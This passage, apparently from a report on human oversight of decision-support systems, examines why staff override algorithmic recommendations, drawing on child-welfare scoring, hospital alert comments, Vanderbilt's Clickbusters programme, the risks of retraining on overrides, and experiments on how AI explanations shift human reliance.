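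De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers were able to override mistaken scores partly because they could still look up the correct history in the county's data system, and partly because they had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The researchers couldn't test either explanation in their study. If the second is right, staff who have never worked without the score may be less likely to notice when it is wrong.

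The workers apparently corrected individual cases without realizing that the inputs were broken. An override review might have found the fault much sooner. Investigations of families with low scores would have stood out, especially if social workers kept finding serious problems in those homes. Recalculating a few of those scores from the original records would have exposed the false zeros.

Even when a score is right, a worker may have good reason to depart from it. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which giving child-protection workers a risk score improved outcomes for children. Workers with the score did not investigate high-scoring children more often, but they did shift their investigations towards children who were at higher risk by other measures. What the caller reports that day, including anything the law requires workers to follow up, often matters more than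 a family's history. The score leaves out the caller's report, and it isn't meant to ensure that workers meet their legal duties.

If a score predicts something other than what staff have to decide, making it more accurate will not fix the mismatch. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) cites research that found this problem with the Allegheny tool. The tool predicted a child's chance of being removed from home over the coming months, which is relevant to the hotline staff's decision, but they were deciding whether someone should visit the family now.

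### What override comments reveal

Workers who override a recommendation can sometimes explain what is wrong with it. At Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, a student reading through overrides of alerts noticed that some of the accompanying comments were furious. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then tested whether such comments could be used to identify broken alerts (*Cranky comments*, 2018).

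Of the 282 rules that had shown an alert to staff between May 2015 and March 2017, the researchers investigated the 120 with at least ten comments. For each rule, they read up to 50 comments, checked the patients' records and examined the rule's logic. They found 62 rules that were broken and another 13 that ignored important information in the patient's record. These 75 rules were 62.5% of those investigated and 27% of all 282.

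One rule warned doctors if a patient on the heart drug digoxin had low potassium or no recent potassium test. Doctors objected that their patients had normal results. The alert was also firing when the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed" for a damaged blood sample. After the repair, the number of alerts fell from 977 a week to 474.

The researchers then asked whether a computer could have picked out the faulty rules from the comments alone. Picking 20 of the 120 rules at random would yield about 12 faulty ones. Aaron and colleagues compared three ways of ranking the rules:

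| Ranking method | Faulty rules among the top 20 | Chance that a faulty rule ranks above a sound one |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per alert | 8 | 49% |
| Share of comments with angry words or punctuation | 16 | 72% |
| Classifier trained on labelled comments | 17 | 74% |

A simple list of angry words did almost as well as the trained classifier, but the number of comments was useless as a guide, probably because people use the comment box for many other purposes. Rubins and colleagues sorted 200 comments from two hospital groups, half from override boxes and half from a separate feedback link. In about 19% of them, users said that the alert had fired inappropriately, and in 14% that it had reached the wrong person. In another 22% they explained an exception for a particular patient, and in 10% they simply accepted the alert or supplied the information it required.

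Aaron and colleagues counted a rule as broken if even one of the alerts they checked contradicted its stated logic, so some of the 62 broken rules may have worked nearly all the time. The count could also leave out some broken rules, because nobody investigated rules with few comments.

Calm comments can be just as useful. Rubins and colleagues describe an alert that warned anaesthetists when a heart-surgery patient had not received a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart. One user commented that the patient had "already received beta blocker". The reviewers found that the rule's list of beta blockers left out carvedilol. Once they added it, the alert fired 97% less often. A search for angry words could easily have missed that comment, and it would barely have changed a count of complaints.

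Reading every comment is safest, and the Boston group's reviewers now do so each day. That takes a lot of time at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where staff left 85,886 comments in a year. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could summarize them. They had two doctors and GPT-4 separately summarize why users overrode each of eight alerts, based on 3,919 comments. Five experts then rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them.

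The experts rated GPT-4's summaries as more complete than the doctors' (3.4 versus 2.7) and equally accurate (4.5 each). One doctor took "ambulatory" to refer to an outpatient clinic, when in these comments it meant that the patient was walking around. The usefulness ratings were 4.0 for GPT-4 and 3.9 for the doctors, a difference that did not meet the study's threshold for statistical significance, although Liu and colleagues call the AI summaries significantly more useful in their abstract.

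The researchers estimated that summarizing a year of comments on 195 alerts would cost about $8, so price is no obstacle. The greater risk is that a summary leaves out the detail needed to find what is wrong with an alert. One reason in GPT-4's output was "specific medical circumstances", which is too vague to act on, while a doctor's summary identified a particular blood test that the alert had timed wrongly. GPT-4 had listed example comments under each reason, but the researchers removed them so that the experts could not tell its summaries from the doctors'. A hospital should keep the examples and link them to the cases. Newer models may write better summaries, but the study didn't test whether any summary led to a better alert.

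Comments and overrides can't reveal an alert that should have appeared but didn't. Wright, Hickman and colleagues found in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016) that such failures were particularly difficult to detect. Wright, Ai and colleagues examined 68 faults at 14 US sites in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (2018) and found that missing and false alerts were both common. Hospitals discovered faults mainly through users' reports, so the true share of missing alerts may be higher.

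### Disagreement without a clear error

A review may find that the system read the case correctly and the person still had reason to disagree. At the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, AI models read scan reports to detect whether a patient's cancer had progressed and predict whether the patient would soon start a new treatment. If both seemed likely, the hospital emailed the patient's doctor a list of suitable clinical trials. *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* (Mazor, Farhat and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized test of these emails with 20,707 patients. The emails did not measurably increase the number who joined a clinical trial.

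Each email asked whether the doctor agreed that it was reasonable to consider a new treatment. Doctors answered 254 of these surveys and disagreed in 44. Mazor and colleagues looked for the likely reasons:

| Apparent reason for disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| Mixed response to treatment, or unclear or slow progression | 27 |
| Patient too ill to start a new treatment | 3 |
| Progression in the central nervous system | 2 |
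| Clear false positive by the AI | 1 |
| No obvious explanation | 5 |
| Other reasons, not itemized | 6 |

An organization that treated all 44 as model errors would try to make the models better at reading scans, but that would have clearly helped in only one case. In most of the others, the question was how much progression justifies a new treatment. The hospital could respond by raising the threshold for an email or describing the finding as uncertain. In the three cases where the patient was too ill, it could look for information about the patient's general health before sending the email.

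The single false positive makes the models look better than they were. For half of the patients assigned to the emails, a research assistant checked each message before it went out. The assistant withheld 269 of 1,158 messages, including 46 because the AI was wrong, so doctors never had the chance to disagree with those. Doctors also answered only 12% of the surveys they received, and those who answered may not have been typical.

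A "false positive" here also means only that a scan report flagged by the treatment model didn't lead to a plan for new treatment within 30 days. About 35% of flagged reports led to such a plan, so most of the model's positive predictions counted as wrong, even though doctors usually agreed that a new treatment was worth considering. The doctors' views came from a survey, and the reasons came from someone reading the records afterwards, so a doctor may have had a different reason that she never wrote down.

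### Testing the explanation

A reviewer can test a stated reason for overriding by checking how often it also applies to recommendations the person accepted. Suppose a loan officer sees 100 recommendations to refuse a loan and overrides 30 of them. In 18 of the 30 (60%), she writes that the applicant has a new job. If 42 of the 70 applicants whose refusals she accepted (also 60%) had new jobs, the new job doesn't explain why she treated the two groups differently. If only 7 of the 70 (10%) had one, her explanation fits her decisions much better. It could still be wrong, for instance if most of the applicants with new jobs also came from her home town.

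Comparison cases matter most for detecting prejudice, since hardly anyone will give it as a reason for overriding. Research by Albright, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that Kentucky judges making bail decisions overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the tool more closely, so part of the racial gap came from differences between judges. A reviewer therefore needs to compare how the same person treats similar cases. An organization could also give staff files from closed cases that differ only in the applicant's name, much as the résumé experiment did.

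A racial difference in overrides doesn't prove prejudice, however. *Rethinking "Risk"* cites a study in which the Allegheny tool's recommendations were racially biased and workers reduced the bias by overriding them. To tell whether overrides add or remove bias, the organization also has to know whether those decisions were right.

Interviews can uncover causes that nobody thought to put on a list, as they did with the hospital that had no primary teams. The interviewer should show the person the file as it stood when she made the decision and ask what she looked at, what she expected to happen and what would have changed her mind. It is better to ask within days of the decision, and to include some recommendations she accepted so that the interview doesn't feel like an accusation. Someone other than her manager should do it. The interviewer can then check parts of her account against the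 record. For example, if she says a contract persuaded her, the log should show that she opened it before she decided.

Reviewers can fool themselves too, especially if they know how a case ended. Suppose an officer approves an applicant who has a new job because of that job, and the applicant then loses it and defaults. A reviewer who knows about the default may conclude that the officer ignored an obvious risk and needs training. If the same reviewer hadn't known, they might have recorded that the officer used a relevant fact the system lacked.

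Later information can enter the data without anyone noticing. By the time De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the Allegheny scores, some records had changed since the original call. For example, the county might have identified a different adult as the suspected abuser. Some of the "errors" workers seemed to detect may therefore have reflected facts nobody had at the time of the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect these changes to have affected the scores less than the false zeros did.

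To limit hindsight bias, reviewers should record the cause before they learn the outcome. Aaron and colleagues took a similar precaution when they trained their classifier. Aaron labelled the comments before investigating the rules, so knowing that a rule was broken couldn't lead her to read a comment as a sign of trouble. The later investigation was less protected, because Aaron had the comments in front of her when she judged each rule, and the second reviewer saw her findings before deciding whether he agreed. Two reviewers working separately would have better shown how much the classification depended on the reviewer.

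Reviewers should not know who made the decision either, but someone has to see whether overrides cluster around particular people. Replacing names with codes mostly solves this, though in a small office colleagues may still recognize each other's cases.

Often the best way to confirm a suspected cause is to remove it and see whether the overrides stop. Alerts fell by about half after the digoxin repair and by 97% once the other rule included carvedilol, which is strong evidence that the reviewers had found real faults. A change like Mayo's would need a comparison, because overrides might also fall as new nurses gain experience or infections become rarer. If the hospital changed the isolation alert at some sites first, and overrides fell just as much at the other sites, it would have to look for another cause.

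## Changing the system and who decides which cases

Once an organization knows why people override, it can repair the system, change which cases the system handles, or limit what people may do with its recommendations. Any of these can reduce overrides without improving decisions. For example, a bank can eliminate overrides by removing the override button.

### Repairing the system

Faulty inputs and rules are usually the easiest causes to fix, provided somebody reports them. Mass General Brigham (formerly Partners HealthCare) and Vanderbilt put a smiling, a neutral and a frowning face on every alert. Clicking a face opens a comment box, and the comment goes immediately to the team that maintains the alerts. Rubins and colleagues describe an alert that one of the two groups built about monoamine oxidase inhibitors, antidepressants that can interact with anaesthetic drugs. Someone had set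 it to appear for every adult patient so that they could take a screenshot, and this version went live by accident. Complaints arrived within minutes of the clinics opening. The team fixed the alert within four hours, by which time it had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. It now appears in one or two a day.

Few people use these links. The two groups received 2,639 comments through them, compared with 623,270 that staff typed while overriding alerts. Mass General Brigham's team spends about an hour each working day reading override comments, and another half-hour on those that need closer clinical review. A frowning face without a comment didn't help, because the team couldn't tell what the user disliked.

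Some repairs change what people see without changing what the system calculates. Staff at one of the groups complained that a set of eight sepsis alerts kept appearing for patients who didn't have sepsis, and that they couldn't tell why. The team added the risk factors, vital signs and test results behind each alert. The alerts appeared as often as before, and the only evidence of improvement is that clinicians seemed to prefer the new version. Explanations may not be enough if an alert rarely tells doctors anything new. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, a clinician at a Mass General Brigham hospital said they didn't think a sepsis flag, which may have been a different one, had ever helped them catch a new case.

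When the system lacks a fact, the fix depends on where that fact is. A Mayo Clinic suicide-risk alert that Al Wahsh and colleagues reviewed relied on diagnoses in the patient's general problem list instead of the diagnosis at admission, so the hospital could have it read a different field. If only a loan applicant knows that she has changed jobs, the software could ask the loan officer about it before recommending anything. If nobody can supply the fact in time, it is better to stop making recommendations for that kind of case.

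Changing a threshold always involves a trade-off. Suppose a system flags 1,000 insurance claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. With a higher threshold, it flags only 400, of which 160 are fraudulent. Staff have 560 fewer honest claims to clear, so overrides will probably fall sharply, but 40 more frauds get through. If missing a fraud does more than 14 times as much harm as holding up an honest claim, the insurer was better off with the old threshold, even if it led to more overrides.

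### Vanderbilt's Clickbusters programme

In 2020, Vanderbilt invited its clinicians to repair or remove alerts themselves. McCoy, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, describe the programme, called Clickbusters. Each participant chose an alert and followed ten steps:

1. Study the alert's logic and what it looks like.
2. Check how often it appears and how often people accept it.
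3. Look up its history, including who built it and why.
4. See it as users do, by examining a sample of cases, reading override comments and writing to the people who receive it most.
5. Review the clinical evidence.
6. Decide whether the alert should exist and how to improve it.
7. Discuss the change with the people responsible.
8. Make the change in a test version.
9. Test it and release it.
10. Measure the result and share it.

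Participants earned more points for working on alerts that were complicated or that staff often overrode, and the winners received a "golden mouse" trophy and gift cards. Each of the two rounds lasted about three months. Twenty-four people took part, four of them in both rounds.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | 29 | 55 | 84 |
| Left unchanged | 12 | 20 | 32 |
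| Modified | 13 | 29 | 42 |
| Turned off | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Estimated fall in weekly firings | 49,026 | 22,201 | 71,227 |

Vanderbilt had started with 419 alerts, which fired 488,425 times a week. Staff accepted 1.5% of them. McCoy and colleagues put the reduction at 15.43%, which is the sum of the two rounds' percentages, but it is 14.6% of the starting total. Vanderbilt University Medical Center reported in a news item that all 71,227 of the weekly firings eliminated were interruptive, meaning that people had to respond before they could continue working. That can't be right, because only 42,982 of the original weekly firings were interruptive.

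More than half of the reduction (40,813 firings a week) came from turning off one alert about managing chronic illness, after a primary care doctor had reviewed it. The rest of the programme removed about 30,000 firings a week, or 6% of the starting total. Vanderbilt University Medical Center mentions some obvious faults, such as an alert for a cardiac rehabilitation programme that no longer existed and flu-shot reminders that appeared while patients were under anaesthesia.

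The first round began in March 2020, when the pandemic was changing how many patients came in and why. McCoy and colleagues tried to adjust for this using alerts that nobody had modified. If those fired 20% less often, the researchers counted only 80% of the fall in the modified alerts. This works for an alert that someone turned off, but it overstates the effect of smaller changes. Suppose a modified alert went from 1,000 firings a week to 800, the same 20% fall as the unmodified alerts. The modification apparently had no effect, but the researchers would still attribute 160 fewer firings a week to it.

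McCoy and colleagues do not report whether patients fared better or worse. An alert that fires 40,000 times a week and is accepted 1.5% of the time still prompts about 600 actions a week. Turning it off does no harm if those actions were unnecessary or would have happened anyway, but counting alerts can't show whether that's the case. Clickbusters also offered a prize for the largest reduction in clicks, which could tempt people to remove useful alerts. Vanderbilt limited this risk by requiring its usual approval for changes and giving points for analyzing an alert even if the participant left it unchanged.

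The programme was fairly cheap. Its leaders spent about 120 hours preparing it, and participants spent anywhere from two hours to more than 20.

### Deciding who handles which cases

Some overrides continue after every sensible repair, because people are better than the system at some kinds of case and worse at others. The organization can then divide the work. Suppose a bank has used the tests described earlier to estimate how many errors it would make under each arrangement:

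| Kind of applicant | Cases | System alone | Person who sees the recommendation | Person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 7,000 | 140 | 210 | 560 |
| Established self-employed | 2,000 | 260 | 180 | 240 |
| New business | 1,000 | 400 | 310 | 150 |
| All | 10,000 | 800 | 700 | 950 |

If the bank has to use one arrangement for every case, it should show people the recommendations. But it would make only 470 errors if it let the system decide the salaried cases, showed people the recommendation for the established self-employed, and hid it for new businesses. For new businesses, the recommendation is so often wrong that it mostly misleads people who would have done well without it.

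The real gain would probably be smaller. The bank is choosing the lowest of several uncertain estimates, and some of them will be low by luck, so it should check the result on new cases. It also has to sort applicants by facts it knows before anyone decides, which rules out "cases the system gets wrong" as a category.

Letting the system decide alone also means there are no more overrides that might reveal a fault. The bank should keep sending some salaried cases to people, and the sample must be large enough to show a change in the error rate. A 2% sample contains 140 cases and about three errors. If the error rate doubled, it would contain about six, which could easily be chance. In a 10% sample, errors would rise from about 14 to about 28, a much clearer warning.

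### Restricting overrides

A less drastic choice is to keep people involved but limit when they can override. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, report how much the power to override cost a car parts retailer. A data-driven tool flagged products to remove from stores, and the company's merchants could keep them. For each product, the retailer followed the tool in about 15% of stores, chosen at random, and followed the merchants in the rest.

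The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They lowered profits for products with flat or declining sales but raised profits for products with growing sales. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) and *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) both link this gain to the short sales history of growing products, which leaves the tool with little data. That is plausible, but growing products may differ from declining ones in other ways, and no experiment could assign a product's stage at random.

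Banning overrides would have raised the retailer's average profit but lost the gains on growing products. A better rule would be to follow the tool for mature and declining products and leave growing ones to the merchants. To use it, the retailer would need to tell which stage a product is in at the time, which is much harder than identifying the stage a year later.

The hiring managers and bail judges discussed earlier also did worse on average when they departed from an algorithm, so the case for restriction doesn't rest on evidence from one retailer. But we can learn little from averages in ordinary periods about what happens when a system breaks or the world changes. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, cite pricing algorithms that, left unsupervised, put a $23 million price on a textbook and priced thousands of products at £0.01. The second mistake cost some small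 vendors up to £100,000. In Allegheny County, workers kept correcting cases while the database was giving the model false zeros.

Overrides can therefore be worth keeping as insurance. Suppose they lose a company €50,000 in a normal year but save it €400,000 in a year when the system fails. They pay for themselves if the system fails in more than one year in nine. Nobody will know that frequency precisely, and overrides protect the company only if people reject the system's recommendations when it fails.

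Restrictions on overrides can preserve much of this protection. Allegheny's workers still overrode many of the wrong "mandatory" labels, although they needed a supervisor's approval. An organization could require approval only in the kinds of case where overrides have done harm, or only for changes in the harmful direction. It could also let any employee stop the system when its output is absurd, even if they can't change individual decisions. Zalando, an online fashion retailer studied by Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, lets algorithms price most products while managers watch and can step in.

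Whatever the restriction, people should be able to record an objection that doesn't change the decision. The organization can later check whether they were right and lift the restriction if conditions have changed.

### The danger of retraining on overrides

If organization A retrained the system on its staff's final decisions, treating them as the right answers, the training data would contain more errors than the system would have made alone. The 600 wrong recommendations that staff accepted would be labeled correct, and the 300 right ones that they overrode would be labeled wrong. Using only the overrides would be worse still, since 60% of them were wrong.

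B's final decisions would make better training data because only 400 are wrong, but training on them would still feed 350 of the system's own mistakes back into it.

Real records have the same problem. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics where staff used a language model. The panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. Unless somebody reviewed the notes, a developer would count all 67 as approved.

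*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) describes a later trial of a similar tool in Kenya. Experts examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had warned of a serious problem. They rated 92% of its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but judged that clinicians were justified in how far they followed it in only 28% of cases. The clinicians' responses would therefore make poor training labels, although they may have responded better in cases without serious warnings.

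Prejudice can spread in the same way. If officers at one branch refuse applicants from a particular neighbourhood, a system retrained on their overrides may recommend those refusals at every branch. If staff elsewhere accept these recommendations, they won't make the overrides that might have exposed the problem.

An overall accuracy score may not reveal this. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reports an experiment in which an image classifier was repeatedly retrained on a mix of correct labels and its own. Over 90 rounds, its training set grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images. The classifier increasingly overused the label "dog", and did so faster when it had supplied more of the labels. Its overall accuracy still rose by 1.6–2.4% because it had more data.

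A system can also pick up one person's habits quickly. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), annotators labelled tweets with suggestions from a model that adapted to their answers. After 40 tweets, each annotator's model differed from the original on at least ten predictions. The annotators corrected many suggestions, but someone who accepted the model's mistakes would have reinforced them.

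Even accurate outcome data can make a system's predictions worse if its recommendations changed the outcomes. Suppose a hospital's model correctly predicts that 300 of 1,000 patients will fall without extra help. Nurses give all 1,000 extra help, and only 100 fall. A model retrained on the new data will estimate the risk at 10%. If the nurses then withdraw the help, 300 will fall. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem and shows that performance can worsen even while the methods for fitting the model improve.

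*Learning from Disagreement* identifies another danger, which it calls suppression bias. Suppose 35 of 50 doctors override a sound recommendation to start a heart-failure drug because they have never prescribed it. A system that treats their overrides as medical judgements will stop recommending the drug, when the doctors needed help using it. The proposed remedy is to estimate each clinician's skill, κ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and learn more from the skilled ones:

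probability of preferring another action = σ((β₀ + β₁κ) × (value of that action − value of the recommendation))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If β₀ is 0.5, β₁ is 3 and the other action is better by one unit, a clinician with no skill prefers it 62% of the time and a fully skilled one 97% of the time. The skilled clinician's choice is therefore much stronger evidence of which action is better.

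This would work only if the organization measured skill separately from agreement with the system. Otherwise it might label a doctor unskilled because she disagrees with the system, and then use that label to dismiss her disagreement. The proposal comes from a company, Altitude, which says validation is under way.

Until there is better evidence, it seems safest to retrain only on cases that someone has reviewed:

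| Record | Fit for training? |
|---|---|
| Override that reviewers found right, based on facts the system had | Yes |
| Override that reviewers found wrong | Yes, with the correct answer as the label |
| Override based on a fact the system lacked | Only after adding that fact to the inputs |
| Override caused by lack of time, skill or means | No, unless reviewers establish the right answer separately |
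| Acceptance that reviewers checked | Yes, with the reviewers' answer as the label |
| Acceptance that nobody checked | No |

Without the missing fact, the system would learn the wrong lesson. If it were given only the applicant's old income in the loan record from 14 March, it would learn to lend to other people on €1,900 a month who have no new job.

The reviewed cases should include a random sample, since training the system only on disputed cases would misrepresent ordinary ones. If reviewers check all 500 overrides but only 10% of acceptances, each reviewed acceptance should count ten times in training. The organization should also set aside some cases that people decided without seeing the recommendation, so the system can't have influenced those decisions. Reviewers should check these cases, and the organization should use them only to test the retrained system.

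### Checking that the change worked

The override rate is a poor measure of whether any of these changes worked. It may fall because the recommendations improved, because overriding became harder, or because people gave up. It may also rise after a good change, for example because people who can now see which facts a score is based on notice when those facts are wrong. The organization should instead compare errors in final decisions before and after the change, weighting them by the harm they do and identifying them the same way both times.

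The bank also needs to know what would have happened without the change. Suppose errors fall from 9% to 6% at branches with a new version of the system, and from 9% to 8% at branches that still use the old one. The new version probably accounts for two of the three percentage points. If every branch had switched on the same day, the bank would have credited the new version with all three.

Managers can learn about a repair's effects by introducing it in stages, though they often object that a good repair should reach everyone quickly. A bank with 12 branches could switch four in January, four in April and four in July, in random order, and compare the switched branches with those still waiting. But an obvious fault, such as the alert that appeared for every adult, should be fixed everywhere at once.

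Small improvements take many cases to detect. The bank would need about 2,900 reviewed decisions from each version, old and new, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 9% to 7%. It would need more if decisions within a branch are similar, as they usually are.

The Kenyan trial shows what a careful evaluation involves. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the language model. They assigned clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who has used the tool with one patient can't easily forget its advice when treating the next. Experts then judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days among 9,347 patients.

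Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans. But treatment failed for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose clinicians didn't have the tool. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may have helped patients modestly or not at all. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest effect on rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would take more than 100,000 patients.

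Most organizations will never have that many cases, so they'll have to use decision errors as the nearest practical measure. They should keep tracking those errors after the trial ends, because a change that works with this year's applicants may fail with next year's.

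## Helping people judge the next recommendation

The bank that compared ways of dividing its cases has learned that its loan officers do worse than the system on salaried applicants and better on new businesses. The officers may not know this. If they did, they could accept more recommendations about salaried applicants and check those about new businesses more carefully.

This kind of feedback shows people how reliable the system has been. Organizations can also help people judge the current recommendation, for example by explaining it or showing how confident the system is.

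### Returning review findings to staff

Suppose the bank keeps showing its officers every recommendation, and after a year gives the team this summary:

| Kind of applicant | Recommendations | Wrong recommendations | Your overrides that corrected an error | Your overrides that created an error | Errors you accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 7,000 | 140 (2%) | 20 | 90 | 120 |
| Established self-employed | 2,000 | 260 (13%) | 130 | 50 | 130 |
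| New business | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 120 | 30 | 280 |

Below the table, the bank should add advice for officers on each kind of applicant and one or two disguised cases. For salaried applicants, the advice might be to override the recommendation only if the file contradicts a figure the system used. For new businesses, where officers caught only 30% of the errors, it might be to reach a decision from the accounts before looking at the recommendation.

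If officers stopped overriding recommendations on salaried applicants, the team would make 70 fewer errors a year. If they also caught 60% of the errors on new businesses, without overriding more correct recommendations than they do now, the team would avoid another 120.

Some of these figures are less certain than they look. If the bank re-decided 10% of the 6,890 salaried acceptances and found 12 errors, the true total could easily be anywhere from about 60 to 210. The summary should give that range, along with a date and the model's version, because an officer who remembers "2% wrong" may stop reading salaried files just when an update has made the model less accurate.

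No study described here tested a summary like this in a workplace. The nearest evidence is in Journal of Management Studies' *The Confidence Equation*, where Kyootai Lee, Wooje Cho and two colleagues summarize their six studies of corporate credit ratings. Over 30 rounds, participants estimated a company's rating, saw an AI's estimate and decided whether to change their own. They also received feedback on how accurate they and the AI had been. Across three sessions, their first estimates moved closer to the AI's and their accuracy improved. They still held on to their first impressions, usually settling between their own estimate and the AI's. Full-time employees behaved much like the other participants.

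The summary describes no group that practised without feedback, so repetition alone may explain some of this improvement. Participants who moved their answers further towards the AI's also made smaller errors, which suggests that the AI was usually more accurate than they were. If so, someone who learned only to trust it more would have improved without learning where it fails.

The researchers also showed participants the company's rating from the previous year. Participants were much more likely to follow the AI if that rating was close to its recommendation. The researchers recommend pointing out when several sources agree, but this could mislead people if the sources aren't independent. If the AI had based its recommendation largely on the previous year's rating, the match would add almost no evidence that the recommendation was right.

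They also recommend a dashboard that compares an employee's predictions, the AI's predictions and the outcomes. For instance, a logistics coordinator could learn from it to override the system in bad weather. The idea is sensible, but they don't report testing it. Shaw and Nave's third experiment supports immediate feedback more directly, although its participants were also paid for right answers.

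Using an AI system without feedback may make people worse at spotting its errors. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research on systems that give direct answers. People relied on these systems more over time, and when the systems later gave wrong guidance, they were less able to notice even obvious errors.

The bank could test its summary by giving it to half of its teams, chosen at random. If the summary works, those teams should override fewer recommendations on salaried applicants and catch more errors on new businesses. If they accept more recommendations for both groups, the summary has increased their trust without making it better informed.

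### Explanations that make people agree

Explanations are supposed to help people spot bad recommendations by showing them the reasons. If an officer sees that the system refused an applicant because of her old income, he can check the file and find her new contract. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) notes that a recommendation alone gives people no such help, so experts tend to rely on their own expertise and novices rely too much on the tool.

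In several recent experiments, however, explanations changed how often people followed the AI without helping them choose when to follow it. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, which holds competitions for projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 entries to a health competition should advance to the next stage. Some worked unaided, some saw a language model's recommendation to advance or reject the entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

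Seeing the AI's recommendation raised evaluators' agreement with it by about 21 percentage points. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an account of the study's latest version by the technology firm Okoone, reports that evaluators who saw the recommendation agreed with it roughly 75% of the time, with or without a rationale. Those who worked unaided reached the same answer as the AI 54% of the time.

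The rationale mattered most when the AI recommended rejection. It made evaluators more willing to reject entries, including some that a panel of four experts thought should advance. The recommendation alone brought decisions closer to the panel's, but adding a rationale removed that improvement. In the 2025 version, however, Lane and colleagues reported that both groups with AI did better than the group without it. In both versions, decisions were no better with the rationale than with the recommendation alone.

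The researchers call the correct rejection of a flawed recommendation a productive override. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the journalist Heather Wright (2026) quotes their conclusion that rationales suppress such overrides "by substituting persuasive text for independent verification". An earlier version of their paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, gives some support for this. The rationale made evaluators follow the AI 12 percentage points more often on matters of judgement, but made no significant difference on matters of fact, which are easier to check.

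Mouse-tracking data from the same version, however, showed that when the AI recommended rejecting an entry on factual grounds, evaluators who clicked around more were more likely to override it, especially if they had a rationale to examine. The rationale may have helped them find mistakes, or people who already disagreed with the AI may have looked for reasons to support their view.

The four experts may also have been wrong about some unconventional entries. MIT Solve, whose staff helped write the study, later used the tool on more than 2,900 applications in 2025. It reports that screening took half as long with no loss of quality, but acknowledges that persuasive rationales could lead reviewers to dismiss unusual ideas.

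Explanations may do more harm when people know something the AI doesn't. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions and then judged 40 candidates, deciding on each one alone before seeing the AI's recommendation. For the first 20 candidates, they and the AI had the same ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which mattered more to the right answer than either education or experience. The researchers told them the AI didn't have this rating.

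| Reasoning shown | Agreement when both had the same information | Agreement when people had the extra rating | Accuracy gained with the extra rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

All three groups relied less on the AI once they knew more than it did, as they should have. But people who saw its reasoning adjusted their reliance less and benefited less from what they knew. Brief reasoning had nearly the same effect as extensive reasoning, so an employer probably can't solve this by shortening the reasoning.

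The loss is fairly small, since even the group with extensive reasoning kept most of the benefit. Part of the difference may also reflect a better start, because the last column measures improvement from the first 20 candidates to the last 20, and seeing the reasoning modestly improved accuracy on the first 20. On the other hand, an officer's vague sense that a payslip looks forged may be easier to argue away than a rating from 1 to 5. Chen and colleagues didn't test that kind of knowledge, or people experienced in the work.

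### Explanations that make people disagree

Some explanations lead people to override an AI more often. Gallaga, in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, describes an experiment by Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues in which an AI predicted from short biographies whether people were teachers or professors. Participants saw each biography with the words that had influenced the prediction highlighted. They were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the highlighted words indicated gender, such as "he" or "she", than when they were relevant to the job, such as "research". The participants suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate.

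This makes sense, because a prediction based partly on the word "she" can still be right. The participants had a reason to complain about the system, but the highlighted word didn't show that this answer was wrong. An organization should give staff a way to report such a concern without having to change the decision.

Employees at Tapestry, the company that owns Coach and Kate Spade, overrode an algorithm more when they could understand it. Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* that researchers compared two algorithms that recommended how many products to send to each store. One was a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. The other was a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales, plus promotions and holidays, and was much harder to follow.

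The employees who allocated products overruled the simple algorithm more often than the other one. Interviews suggested that they made up stories about why it had recommended a number, then used those stories to justify changing the number. Where the two algorithms performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to lower sales and more empty shelves.

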